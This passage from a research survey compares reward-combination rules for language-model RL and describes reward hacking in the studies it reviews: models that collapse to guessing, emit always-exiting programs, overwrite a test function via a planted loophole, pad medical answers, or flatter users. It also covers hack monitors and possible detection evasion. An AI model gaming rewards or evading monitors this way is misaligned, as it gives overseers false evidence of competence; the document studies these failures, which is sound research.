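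The gate lowers accuracy slightly more when accuracy is measured on single answers. With the brevity reward, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8% on the larger model and from 31.0% to 28.2% on the smaller one. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much a developer values answers that are both correct and brief. On the larger model, the gate raised the share of such answers from 11.8% to 33.2%. On the smaller model, the share reached 16.4% with the gate and 15.4% with the weighted sum, a difference smaller than the noise of about 2 points that Li and colleagues estimate in their held-out scores.

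Before training, the answers averaged 479 and 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off before reaching a final answer. The larger model was correct only 5% of the time at the start, while a bare guess was correct about 20% of the time. Moving from cut-off reasoning to guessing therefore raised both rewards at first. Under every rule where Qwen3-4B collapsed to guessing, it still improved on its starting score, but it did worse than when it was trained on correctness alone.

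Every rule was tested with the same starting model, data and number of steps, but the resulting models differed in how brief their answers were. On Qwen3-4B, 70.5% of the gated model's answers met the length target by the end of training, compared with all of the answers under the competing rules. The paper gives one result for each rule and setting, but two of the rules provide an accidental repeat. Li and colleagues also tried the logarithmic sum from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which gives the same normalized advantages as the equal sum when both rewards are yes-or-no. Its accuracy came within 1 point of the equal sum's in all four settings, so the large collapses are unlikely to be due to chance.

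### Why the minimum and the constraint method failed

Each trained model can also be scored under rules it was not trained on. The table below does this for the brevity runs on Qwen3-4B, using the reported shares of correct answers, brief answers and answers that were both.

| Rule used in training | Score under equal sum | Score under 0.9 and 0.1 | Score under minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.604 | 0.286 | 0.207 |
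| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.600 | 0.280 | 0.200 |
| Minimum | 0.603 | 0.285 | 0.205 |
| Gate | 0.572 | 0.465 | 0.332 |
| Correctness only | 0.351 | 0.473 | 0.118 |

Models that guess score highest under the equal sum, so its failure lies in the reward itself. Under both the minimum and the weighted sum, the gated model scores much higher than the model trained on that reward. In the minimum and weighted-sum runs, then, training settled on a policy that was poor even by its own reward.

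The minimum rewarded only answers that were both correct and brief, and before training just 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers met both conditions. At most about 2% of groups of eight answers would contain such an answer, and the other groups would give no signal. The few rewarded answers were short ones that happened to be right, and many were probably guesses. The gate also rewarded long correct solutions, so the model could learn the maths first.

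The minimum gave different results with the negative-answer reward. About 95% of problems have no correct negative answer, so under the minimum every answer to them earned zero. The smaller model learned from the remaining 5% and stalled at a pass@4 of 0.387. The larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.051. Answering with a negative number loses no reward on the 95% of problems and sometimes earns some on the rest.

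The constraint method required at least half of the answers to earn the brevity reward. Its multiplier started at 0.5 and, once the model met the target, fell to zero within about 20 steps. The model then trained on correctness alone but still ended with nine-token guesses. On Qwen3-4B, the model that learned to guess under the equal sum had a pass@4 of 0.220 and a single-answer accuracy of 0.207, so its four samples nearly always succeeded or failed together. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose samples all receive the same reward, which probably explains why removing the brevity reward didn't bring the reasoning back.

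The brevity target was reasonable, since the gated models gave brief answers 55% and 71% of the time. The same target makes little sense for negative answers, because if half of all answers must be negative and only 5% of problems have negative solutions, no model can be correct more than about 55% of the time. That setting is therefore a poor test of constraint methods, although the models' accuracy of 3% was far below this limit.

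Li and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to the equal sum. At a strength of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at a strength of 1 they barely learned anything.

### How far the weights were tuned

The weighted sum's result with negative answers is the main exception to the gate's advantage. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reached a pass@4 of 0.616 on Qwen3-4B, within the noise of the gate's 0.632, but only 0.040 on Qwen3-1.7B. Rubric Dropout, which ignores the side reward for a random half of the groups and uses the equal sum for the rest, also did much better on the larger model. Its single-answer accuracy with negative answers was 48.8% there and 2.8% on the smaller model. Since both methods weaken the side reward and both worked on the larger model, the weighted sum's success there was probably not just luck.

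A likely explanation, which the paper does not test, is that Qwen3-4B learned to solve problems before it found the shortcut. Few groups would then have lacked a correct answer, so normalization would rarely have cancelled the small side weight. With the brevity reward, both models collapsed under both methods, perhaps because a short guess is right far more often than an automatic negative answer.

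Li and colleagues then varied the side weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on Qwen3-1.7B, using the negative-answer reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% accuracy. The gate and correctness-only training both reached 31% accuracy. The sweep covered only one model and one side reward, and it included no weight below 0.1. It also left out brevity, for which a developer would have reason to tune the weight. A developer who knew that the negative-answer reward was faulty would set its weight to zero.

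A smaller weight combined with Dr.GRPO, which does not cancel small weights, would have been a more informative test. The experiments used Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, which the theory already predicts will fail, and used separate normalization only with equal weights too. The results are strong evidence against the equal sum and against weights of 0.9 and 0.1 under ordinary GRPO on these hard problems, but they do not show how the gate compares with the best weighted sum.

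On the brevity task, the search over $\lambda$ was wider for the gated reward, running from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, and no run collapsed. But short wrong answers still made up 38.6% of all answers at $\lambda = 1$, even though they earned no reward. After training on correctness alone, only 11.4% of all answers were short, whether right or wrong. The model seems to have generalized brevity from problems it could solve to problems it couldn't.

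### Larger models and easier problems

The results on other models depend heavily on the side reward. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open-weight models from Meta, were trained on easier problems, which they could already solve about half the time. With the negative-answer reward, the gate reached a pass@4 of about 0.94 on both models, as good as training on correctness alone. The equal sum fell to about 0.08. The minimum reached only 0.083 on the smaller model and 0.235 on the larger one, far below the starting models' 0.811 and 0.873. These runs did not test a sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

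With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, the gap between the rules was much smaller. The gate reached accuracies of 65.7% and 62.7%. The minimum stayed between 55% and 62% on both models, and the constraint method stayed above 60%. At least 93% of answers were brief under the minimum, compared with 62% and 80% under the gate, so the gate's small lead in accuracy could come from allowing longer answers. Rewarding correctness alone gave 76.6% on both models, at least 10 points more than any rule that shortened answers.

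These runs allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and the models often succeeded from the start. Models rewarded only for correct, brief answers therefore had far more successes to learn from than they did on the hard problems. Results with the equally weighted sum were less predictable. The larger Llama kept most of its accuracy, but the smaller one collapsed to guesses of six to eight tokens.

Problems can also be too hard for accuracy to reveal a difference between rewards. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on the hard Big-Math problems, it reached only 20.1% accuracy with the correctness reward alone, 17.9% with the gated reward and 17.2% with the equal sum. The equal-sum model had stopped reasoning and was guessing, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no sign of this.

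Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, with a 4,096-token limit. Training on correctness alone gave 70.8% accuracy. With a reward for answers under 512 tokens, the gate reached 66.3% and the equal sum 57.9%. The equal sum's run had swung between short guesses and longer solutions before reaching that result. With the negative-answer reward, the equal sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%.

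Some runs on the two smaller Qwen models combined rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The equal sum and Rubric Dropout ended below 2% accuracy in every case. The gate reached 25.5% and 45.2%, which were 82% and 90% of the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

### Fast programs and programs that exit at once

For programming, Li and colleagues filtered an existing problem set called DeepCoder, keeping problems whose human-written solution passed every test and needed at least 10 milliseconds of processor time on a large input. This left 3,741 problems for training and 185 for evaluation. The main reward was 1 for passing all the tests. One side reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other was for running in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did on the evaluation problems.

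The results below are again pass@4.

| Rule | 1.7B, fast | 1.7B, exits at once | 4B, fast | 4B, exits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Equal sum with Dr.GRPO | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.391 | 0.075 |
| Separate normalization | 0.148 | 0.016 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
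| Gate | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

All three competing rules made both models worse than before training. These runs therefore count as reward hacking even when compared with the starting model, unlike the brevity runs in maths. Many of the programs printed a constant without reading the input. The shortcut was also easy to find, because 64% of the smaller model's programs and 30% of the larger model's already exited within 3 milliseconds before training.

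The gated reward matched the correctness-only reward in every setting. On Qwen3-1.7B it scored 0.355 against 0.325, a small lead of five or six of the 185 problems. It also cut average running time from 359 to 307 milliseconds on the smaller model and from 486 to 434 on the larger one.

The gate less clearly increased the share of programs that were both correct and fast. On Qwen3-4B, 21.5% of the gated model's programs were correct and faster than the human solution, up from 16.4% when training rewarded correctness alone. Separate normalization reached 20.8% and the equal sum 20.1%. The gate's main benefit on this model was therefore to preserve correct programs that were slow. On Qwen3-1.7B, the gate did not increase the share of correct, fast programs.

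These runs all used the same model, data, training length and timing equipment. The programming experiments did not test the minimum, the constraint method or any sum with unequal weights, so they provide no evidence about a tuned weighted sum.

### A length limit that most correct answers can meet

Liu and colleagues compared a gate with a lower weight more closely, in much milder conditions. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps on competition maths. The side reward was 1 if the answer was at most 4,000 tokens long and, in the gated version, also correct. They tested both versions with side-reward weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, under both ordinary GRPO and their own method, which normalizes each reward separately.

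Each entry below gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, followed by the average percentage of answers over the length limit. The starting model had an accuracy of 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers were over the limit.

| Side weight | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | Separate normalization, sum | Separate normalization, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
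| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

No version collapsed, and even the equal sum slightly raised the starting model's average accuracy. Nearly half of the starting model's answers already met the length limit, so correct answers within the limit were probably common. The two goals were far more compatible, in the theory's sense, than in Li and colleagues' hard maths runs.

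Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that gating an easy reward on a hard one sets priorities more effectively than changing the weights. Under ordinary GRPO with a weight of 1, the gate gave the same accuracy as the sum but about twelve times as many overlong answers. The sum with a weight of 0.25 was more accurate than that gate and gave fewer overlong answers. On AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, the gated and summed models both scored 53.3%, but 29.2% of the gated model's answers were too long, compared with 4.9% for the sum.

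The gate was more accurate than the sum when combined with a lower weight or separate normalization. With separate normalization, the gate at full weight reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the best sum, but the gate's share of overlong answers rose from 1.6% to 4.9%. A developer might accept that trade-off, but it doesn't show that the gate would be more accurate if both methods produced the same share of overlong answers. The lowest weight tested was 0.25, and a smaller one might have allowed the sum more long answers and higher accuracy too. No run rewarded correctness alone, so it is unknown how much the length reward itself affected accuracy.

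Changing the length reward's weight had a more regular effect with the gate. Under ordinary GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the gated model's share of overlong answers from 10.7% to 20.2%. With the weighted sum, the share barely changed until the weight reached 0.25. The gate also kept the drop in correctness early in training small. Without it, correctness fell further as the model quickly learned to meet the length limit, and then had to recover.

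All these runs used the same starting model, data and training length, but the gated runs probably trained on a different mix of problems. Training skipped groups in which every answer earned the same total. Under the gate, this includes every group with no correct answer, whereas under the sum such a group still counts if some of its answers are within the length limit and others exceed it. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs for tool calling but not for this comparison. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than 3 points.

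### Paying for tool use only with a correct judgment

In some tasks, the side reward teaches a skill the model needs for the main goal. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the better of two long answers. The model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. It received a main reward for choosing correctly and a side reward for using a suitable search tool. The standard version gated the side reward, which had half weight and counted only when the final choice was correct.

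Hu and colleagues compared this gate with three changes to the reward. When they removed the tool reward, the model stopped searching and its performance dropped noticeably. The best weight for this side reward is therefore above zero, unlike the weight for negative answers in maths. When they doubled the tool reward's weight but kept the gate, the two weights gave average accuracies of 89.6% and 86.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither figure matches the 91.3% reported for the model in the main results, so small differences here mean little.

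The third change gave the model the tool reward whether or not its choice was correct. The model then searched excessively in both training and evaluation. Hu and colleagues call this reward hacking and credit the gate with preventing it. But they give no accuracy for the ungated model, so it is unclear whether its judgments got worse or it only made unnecessary searches. The result would meet the definition of reward hacking used here only if the judgments got worse.

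A gate is also fairly weak when there are only two possible answers. A model that picks at random is correct half the time, so it still gets half of the available tool rewards, even if its searches are pointless.

The ablation used the same model and training data throughout, but the reward may have changed in more than one way. The ungated total could fall to −0.5, which suggests a penalty for poor tool use. According to the paper's description, the gated version gives poor tool use a reward of zero. The experiment shows that an ungated reward can encourage excessive searching at one weight. Hu and colleagues did not try lower weights without the gate, so the experiment does not compare the gate with a tuned sum. They also do not report repeated runs.

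### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

All the experiments so far assume that the check on the main goal works. A benchmark of training methods for coding tested what happens when the model can bypass that check. Qwen3-4B was trained on 992 medium and hard problems from Leetcode, a site for programming practice, with a deliberate loophole that let it replace the function that tested its programs. Without any countermeasure, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and then exploited it in about 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems.

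The benchmark compared two uses of a monitor that flags suspected hacks. The first subtracts a penalty from the reward for a flagged answer, equal to the reward for a correct program. The second, called screening, discards flagged answers so that they have no direct effect on the update. With the penalty, the total reward is a weighted sum with a negative term. If the monitor is always right, the penalty acts like a gate, because it cancels the correctness reward exactly when the model got it by hacking.

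Each method used the same model, training problems and types of monitor, with three random seeds per condition. Some monitors used the true labels, and in some of those conditions the researchers flipped a fixed share of the labels to simulate errors. Other monitors used either a classifier that read the model's internal activations or a separate judge model.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
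| True labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Activation classifier | No runs taken over by hacking | 1 of 3 runs taken over |
| Judge model | Still gave protection | 2 of 3 runs taken over |

With the true labels, both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole, and the difference was statistically significant. The developers found this surprising and did not establish the cause. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Most runs either had almost no hacking or ended with a lot of it, so an average over three seeds can hide very different outcomes.

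Penalties protected better against reward hacking than screening did, but they reduced coding performance more when the monitor was wrong. At the same monitor accuracy, screening kept 2.3 percentage points more coding performance (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm under screening only removes an honest answer from the update, while a false alarm under a penalty teaches the model to avoid that answer. When the monitor was a judge model that was right only about half the time during training, both methods substantially reduced what the trained model learned about coding.

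Screening was weaker partly because it discarded hacks without penalising them, so related behaviour could still grow in the answers the monitor kept. When the monitor discarded most of a batch, the few hacks it missed also had a large influence on the update. In the runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training. There were too few such runs to establish whether the models had learned to avoid detection.

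The size of a penalty matters for the same reason as any other weight. A correct program earned 3, and correct formatting earned 0.5. Suppose a monitor is wrong 10% of the time, both when it sees a hack and when it sees an honest answer. With a penalty of $P$, the average rewards are

$$\text{successful hack: } 3.5 - 0.9P, \qquad \text{honest wrong answer: } 0.5 - 0.1P .$$

With the benchmark's penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest wrong answer earns 0.2, so hacking is still the better choice for a model that can't solve the problem. One of the three runs with this monitor ended in widespread hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The hack earns less than the honest wrong answer once the penalty exceeds 3.75. A gate that sets the whole reward to zero for any flagged answer would also make the hack the worse choice in this case, giving 0.35 for the hack and 0.45 for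 the honest wrong answer.

The benchmark did not test larger penalties or that gate. A larger penalty would also take more reward away from each honest answer that is wrongly flagged, while a zero reward takes away only what that answer would have earned.

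## Training experiments with rubric-scored answers

A program can't check medical advice or an essay the way it can check a maths answer, so developers score them with a judge model and a rubric, often with 20 or 30 criteria. The trained model can exploit the judge's mistakes and gaps in the rubric, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the combination rule.

### From a rubric to a reward

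The usual reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total positive weight:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i} ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ is true of the answer and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes something the answer should avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. Omitting an essential item is supposed to invalidate the answer, but under a weighted sum it costs only that item's share of the total.

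One rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores answers to a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8. An answer therefore earns 80% as much for repeating what the user said as for listing the warning signs.

The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts these criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends by stating what makes an answer fail. An answer fails the emergency group, for example, if it presents the situation as non-urgent. An answer gets a group's weight only if it satisfies the whole paragraph. But an answer that fails the emergency group and passes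 the other three still gets 75% of the reward.

ProRubric, as described, multiplies the verdicts within each group, but in the runs the judge reads each group as one item and returns a single verdict. The experiments therefore change the judge's task as well as the combination rule.

### The medical runs

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B using GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt, three seeds and no KL penalty. Doubao-mini judged answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the finished models.

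Both evaluation scores come from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage uses criteria written for each conversation. These resemble the training rubrics, so coverage stands in for the training reward. Appropriateness, the gold score, uses physician-written consensus criteria that the researchers kept out of training. One is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on such criteria almost as closely as the average physician did (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

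The table gives average results for the 4B model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Reweighted sum | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
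| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the weighted sum led to clear reward hacking, with coverage rising by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1 points. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model trained this way replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. The ProRubric model used about half as many characters and met both criteria.

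Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, about a third of the loss. The worst of the three seeds with grouping scored 31.9, above the weighted sum's best seed at 28.4. Moving away from a criterion-by-criterion sum also helped on the 8B model, where appropriateness was 29.5 with the weighted sum, 40.9 with grouping, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score.

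The improvement does not depend on a hard gate. The partial-credit version scores each group from 0 to 3, and its appropriateness is half a point below ProRubric's, well within the variation between seeds. The overall score has no groups or thresholds. The researchers therefore do not claim that hard conjunction is the better operator. They note that in all the better versions, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward on its own.

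In all of those versions, the judge also considers several criteria together, so it may mark down a rambling answer that would pass each one separately. Multiplying separate verdicts in software would test this, but the paper reports no such run.

Putting every criterion in one group left about two thirds of prompts without a learning signal. Appropriateness did not fall, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with ProRubric's two to five groups. That drop is small given how much of the signal was lost, and not much larger than the variation between seeds.

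### Why every variant stayed below the untrained model

All the trained models in the table score at least 17 points below the untrained one on appropriateness. The paper calls this a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the case-specific criteria. But the researchers also fine-tuned the same model to imitate example answers supplied with the rubric dataset. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, so higher coverage does not require worse judgment. However, imitation lowered the 8B model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 12 points.

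A more likely reason is that ProRubric still rewards extra material. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how each reward changed on a 0–100 scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
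| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping stopped the model from earning reward by just naming things, and the failure clauses penalized needless tests. But deleting the most important advice still barely lowered the reward, perhaps because most of the affected groups had already failed for other reasons. In another test, on 35 medical answers, appending relevant material raised the weighted-sum reward by 41 points and ProRubric's by 49, so the incentive to write long answers was at least as strong under ProRubric.

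ProRubric mainly slowed the decline in appropriateness. In a repeat of the 4B runs, scored on 300 prompts, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, the score was 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at step 300, close to the weighted sum's score at step 50.

### Controls for length, KL penalty and judge

Long answers alone do not explain the loss. Halving the token limit made the weighted-sum model's answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. These answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length, so the experiment does not show how brief answers would score. In a separate test, both models had to answer within 2,048 tokens, and a judge compared the answers without seeing a rubric. ProRubric won 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine.

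The KL penalty had a larger effect. Each entry below gives appropriateness, then coverage.

| KL strength | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

The KL penalty rescued the weighted sum only at a strength of 0.04, where the model kept about a third of its gain in coverage. That row comes closest to comparing the models at equal training progress, because both have a coverage of 28.4. ProRubric leads there by 4.3 points, less than the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance. At 0.01, it leads by 20 points and also has higher coverage. Its advantage is real, but the headline figure of 10.8 points applies only to training without a KL penalty.

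Changing how the criteria were combined also improved scores under other judges, but the results for ProRubric's rewriting were mixed. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, gave 33.7 to the untrained model, 14.4 to the weighted sum, 22.4 to the grouped original criteria and 20.3 to ProRubric. Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, scored ProRubric above the grouped original criteria, at 75.9 to 73.9. Its scores also fell much less under the weighted sum, from 78.0 to 69.8. A developer who evaluated the model with a judge similar to the training judge would therefore have missed most of the damage from the weighted sum.

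DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared medical answers without a rubric, and both chose the untrained model's answers over the weighted-sum model's, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in 67% of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, which could have biased its scores. When another model wrote the groups, appropriateness was 38.1 instead of 39.8 on the same seed, so any such bias was probably small.

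### How strong was the reweighted sum?

The study tried to improve the weights only once, by tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing formatting and duplicate criteria, and giving criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness did not improve.

This was a weak baseline. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the list. If all criteria had started with equal weights, tripling the weights of the critical ones would have raised their share of the positive weight to only 38%. They would have needed about five times their original weight to outweigh everything else combined. The penalty was also small compared with the weights of 7 to 10 on the car-accident criteria the paper quotes.

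A larger nominal weight may not give a criterion much more influence, because the weight is multiplied by a score gap that differs between criteria. Fan and colleagues found that this gap varied widely even with yes-or-no verdicts, with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.37 across criteria. If the gap is 0.35 for a critical criterion and 0.71 for an ordinary one, giving the critical criterion three times the weight of the ordinary one gives it only about 1.5 times the influence.

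The researchers tried three strengths of KL penalty but only one set of new weights, so their result rules out a modest adjustment of the weights but does not rule out a well-tuned weighted sum.

### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare across domains, the researchers used 200 prompts from each and four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, avoiding padding, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show the change from the untrained 4B model.

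| Domain | Untrained score | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum improved the model substantially, but the paper does not establish why. On science tasks, changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points. Rewriting each criterion individually but still summing the scores recovered about 2 points. ProRubric, which both rewrites and groups the criteria, recovered 7.5 points.

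Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 for the other rubrics, and many require a real derivation. Naming an item without analysing it left the weighted-sum reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers, so grouping had less of this behaviour to prevent. It is also unclear how much training on the weighted-sum reward harmed science answers. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the weighted-sum model to the untrained one in 262 of 300 science comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to completeness than to brevity.

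ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a test of how fully a model answers scholarly questions. It scored 61.1 against 62.9 with the 4B model, and 64.9 against 65.8 with the 8B model. ProRubric's answers tended to summarize the main methods and leave out niche ones. The 4B difference is within the variation between seeds, but a real loss is plausible because the task rewards long lists. Across all seven benchmarks, ProRubric's average was higher than the weighted sum's, by 1.3 points at 4B and 1.8 points at 8B.

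### Prerequisites among criteria

Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should depend on the evidence being accurate. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, used a language model to map these dependencies for each rubric, then reduced the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite was in doubt. With one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

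$$q_i = p_i\,\bigl[\,q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda\,\bigr],$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's score for the criterion, $q_j$ is the score for its prerequisite, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. They set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all. The total reward is still a weighted sum, but of the adjusted scores.

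Suppose a criterion scores 0.9 and its strong prerequisite scores 0.45. The adjusted score is 0.50, and it rises to 0.58 if the prerequisite scores 0.55 instead. With a hard gate at 0.5, the same change would raise the score from 0 to 0.9, so a small error by the judge could decide whether the criterion's score counts in full or not at all.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, with three runs per method. All runs used the same data, rubrics and judge. A larger judge model scored the results. The table shows averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

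| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate on prerequisites | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft adjustment | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Weighted sum with rewritten criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |

The hard gate did worse than the weighted sum on both models. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy verdicts, which caused the gate to remove valid credit. When a criterion and one of its prerequisites both appeared to hold, the hard gate kept only 19% of the credit, presumably because another prerequisite had failed, while the soft adjustment kept 27%. Random dependencies gave no improvement over the weighted sum on the medical benchmark, so the soft adjustment's advantage depended on sensible links between criteria.

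The last row of the table is a useful control, in which Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depended on it and used the ordinary weighted sum. This produced slightly more than half of the soft adjustment's gain. Clearer criteria can therefore provide much of the benefit of changing the combination rule.

These results are weaker evidence about reward hacking than about learning. A different judge produced the main scores, but it used the same kind of rubric that the models trained on, and the main comparison includes no untrained model. In a separate blind comparison, human annotators preferred the soft adjustment to the weighted sum in 73% of non-tied pairs, but they rated how well answers fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would consider them correct.

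### Veto rules

A veto gives an answer zero reward if it fails one critical check, whatever its other merits. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, added a veto after the model in early runs of their system, Rubicon, learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, then built a filter to veto any answer that opened with praise for the user's question or contained praise for the answer itself.

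Huang and colleagues report that the veto prevented sudden reward spikes and allowed longer training. Their model, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 70.5 across seven writing, emotional-intelligence and instruction-following benchmarks, up from 65.3 for the starting model. But the system also used new rubrics, selected data and two stages of training, so this comparison cannot show how much the veto contributed.

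It also doesn't show that a veto works better than a penalty in a weighted sum. If the penalty is larger than the highest possible reward, every flagged answer earns less than every unflagged one, as it would under a veto. The new detector may matter more than how its flags affect the reward. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar design, multiplying the rubric score by pass-or-fail checks for hacking.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a veto to ordinary quality criteria when scoring answers to questions about images. The reward is zero if any essential criterion fails, or if two or more are only partly met. With three sets of training data, this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on automatic answer checks alone. The method adds both the rubric and the veto, so this comparison does not isolate the veto's effect either.

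### Faulty aggregation or incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported the same reversal before the ProRubric study but explained it differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with a weighted-sum reward, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the results.

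Training with the weak judge increasingly rewarded answers for credit given in error. Among medical criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, the share where all three frontier models rejected that credit rose from 39% to 65%, while it stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The strong judge did not eliminate reward hacking, however. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

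Mahmoud and colleagues blame the contents of the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for checking for errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what it should include.

| | Faulty aggregation | Incomplete rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Mahmoud and colleagues |
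| Proposed cause | Easy criteria make up for a missed critical one | Few criteria penalize errors, padding or irrelevance |
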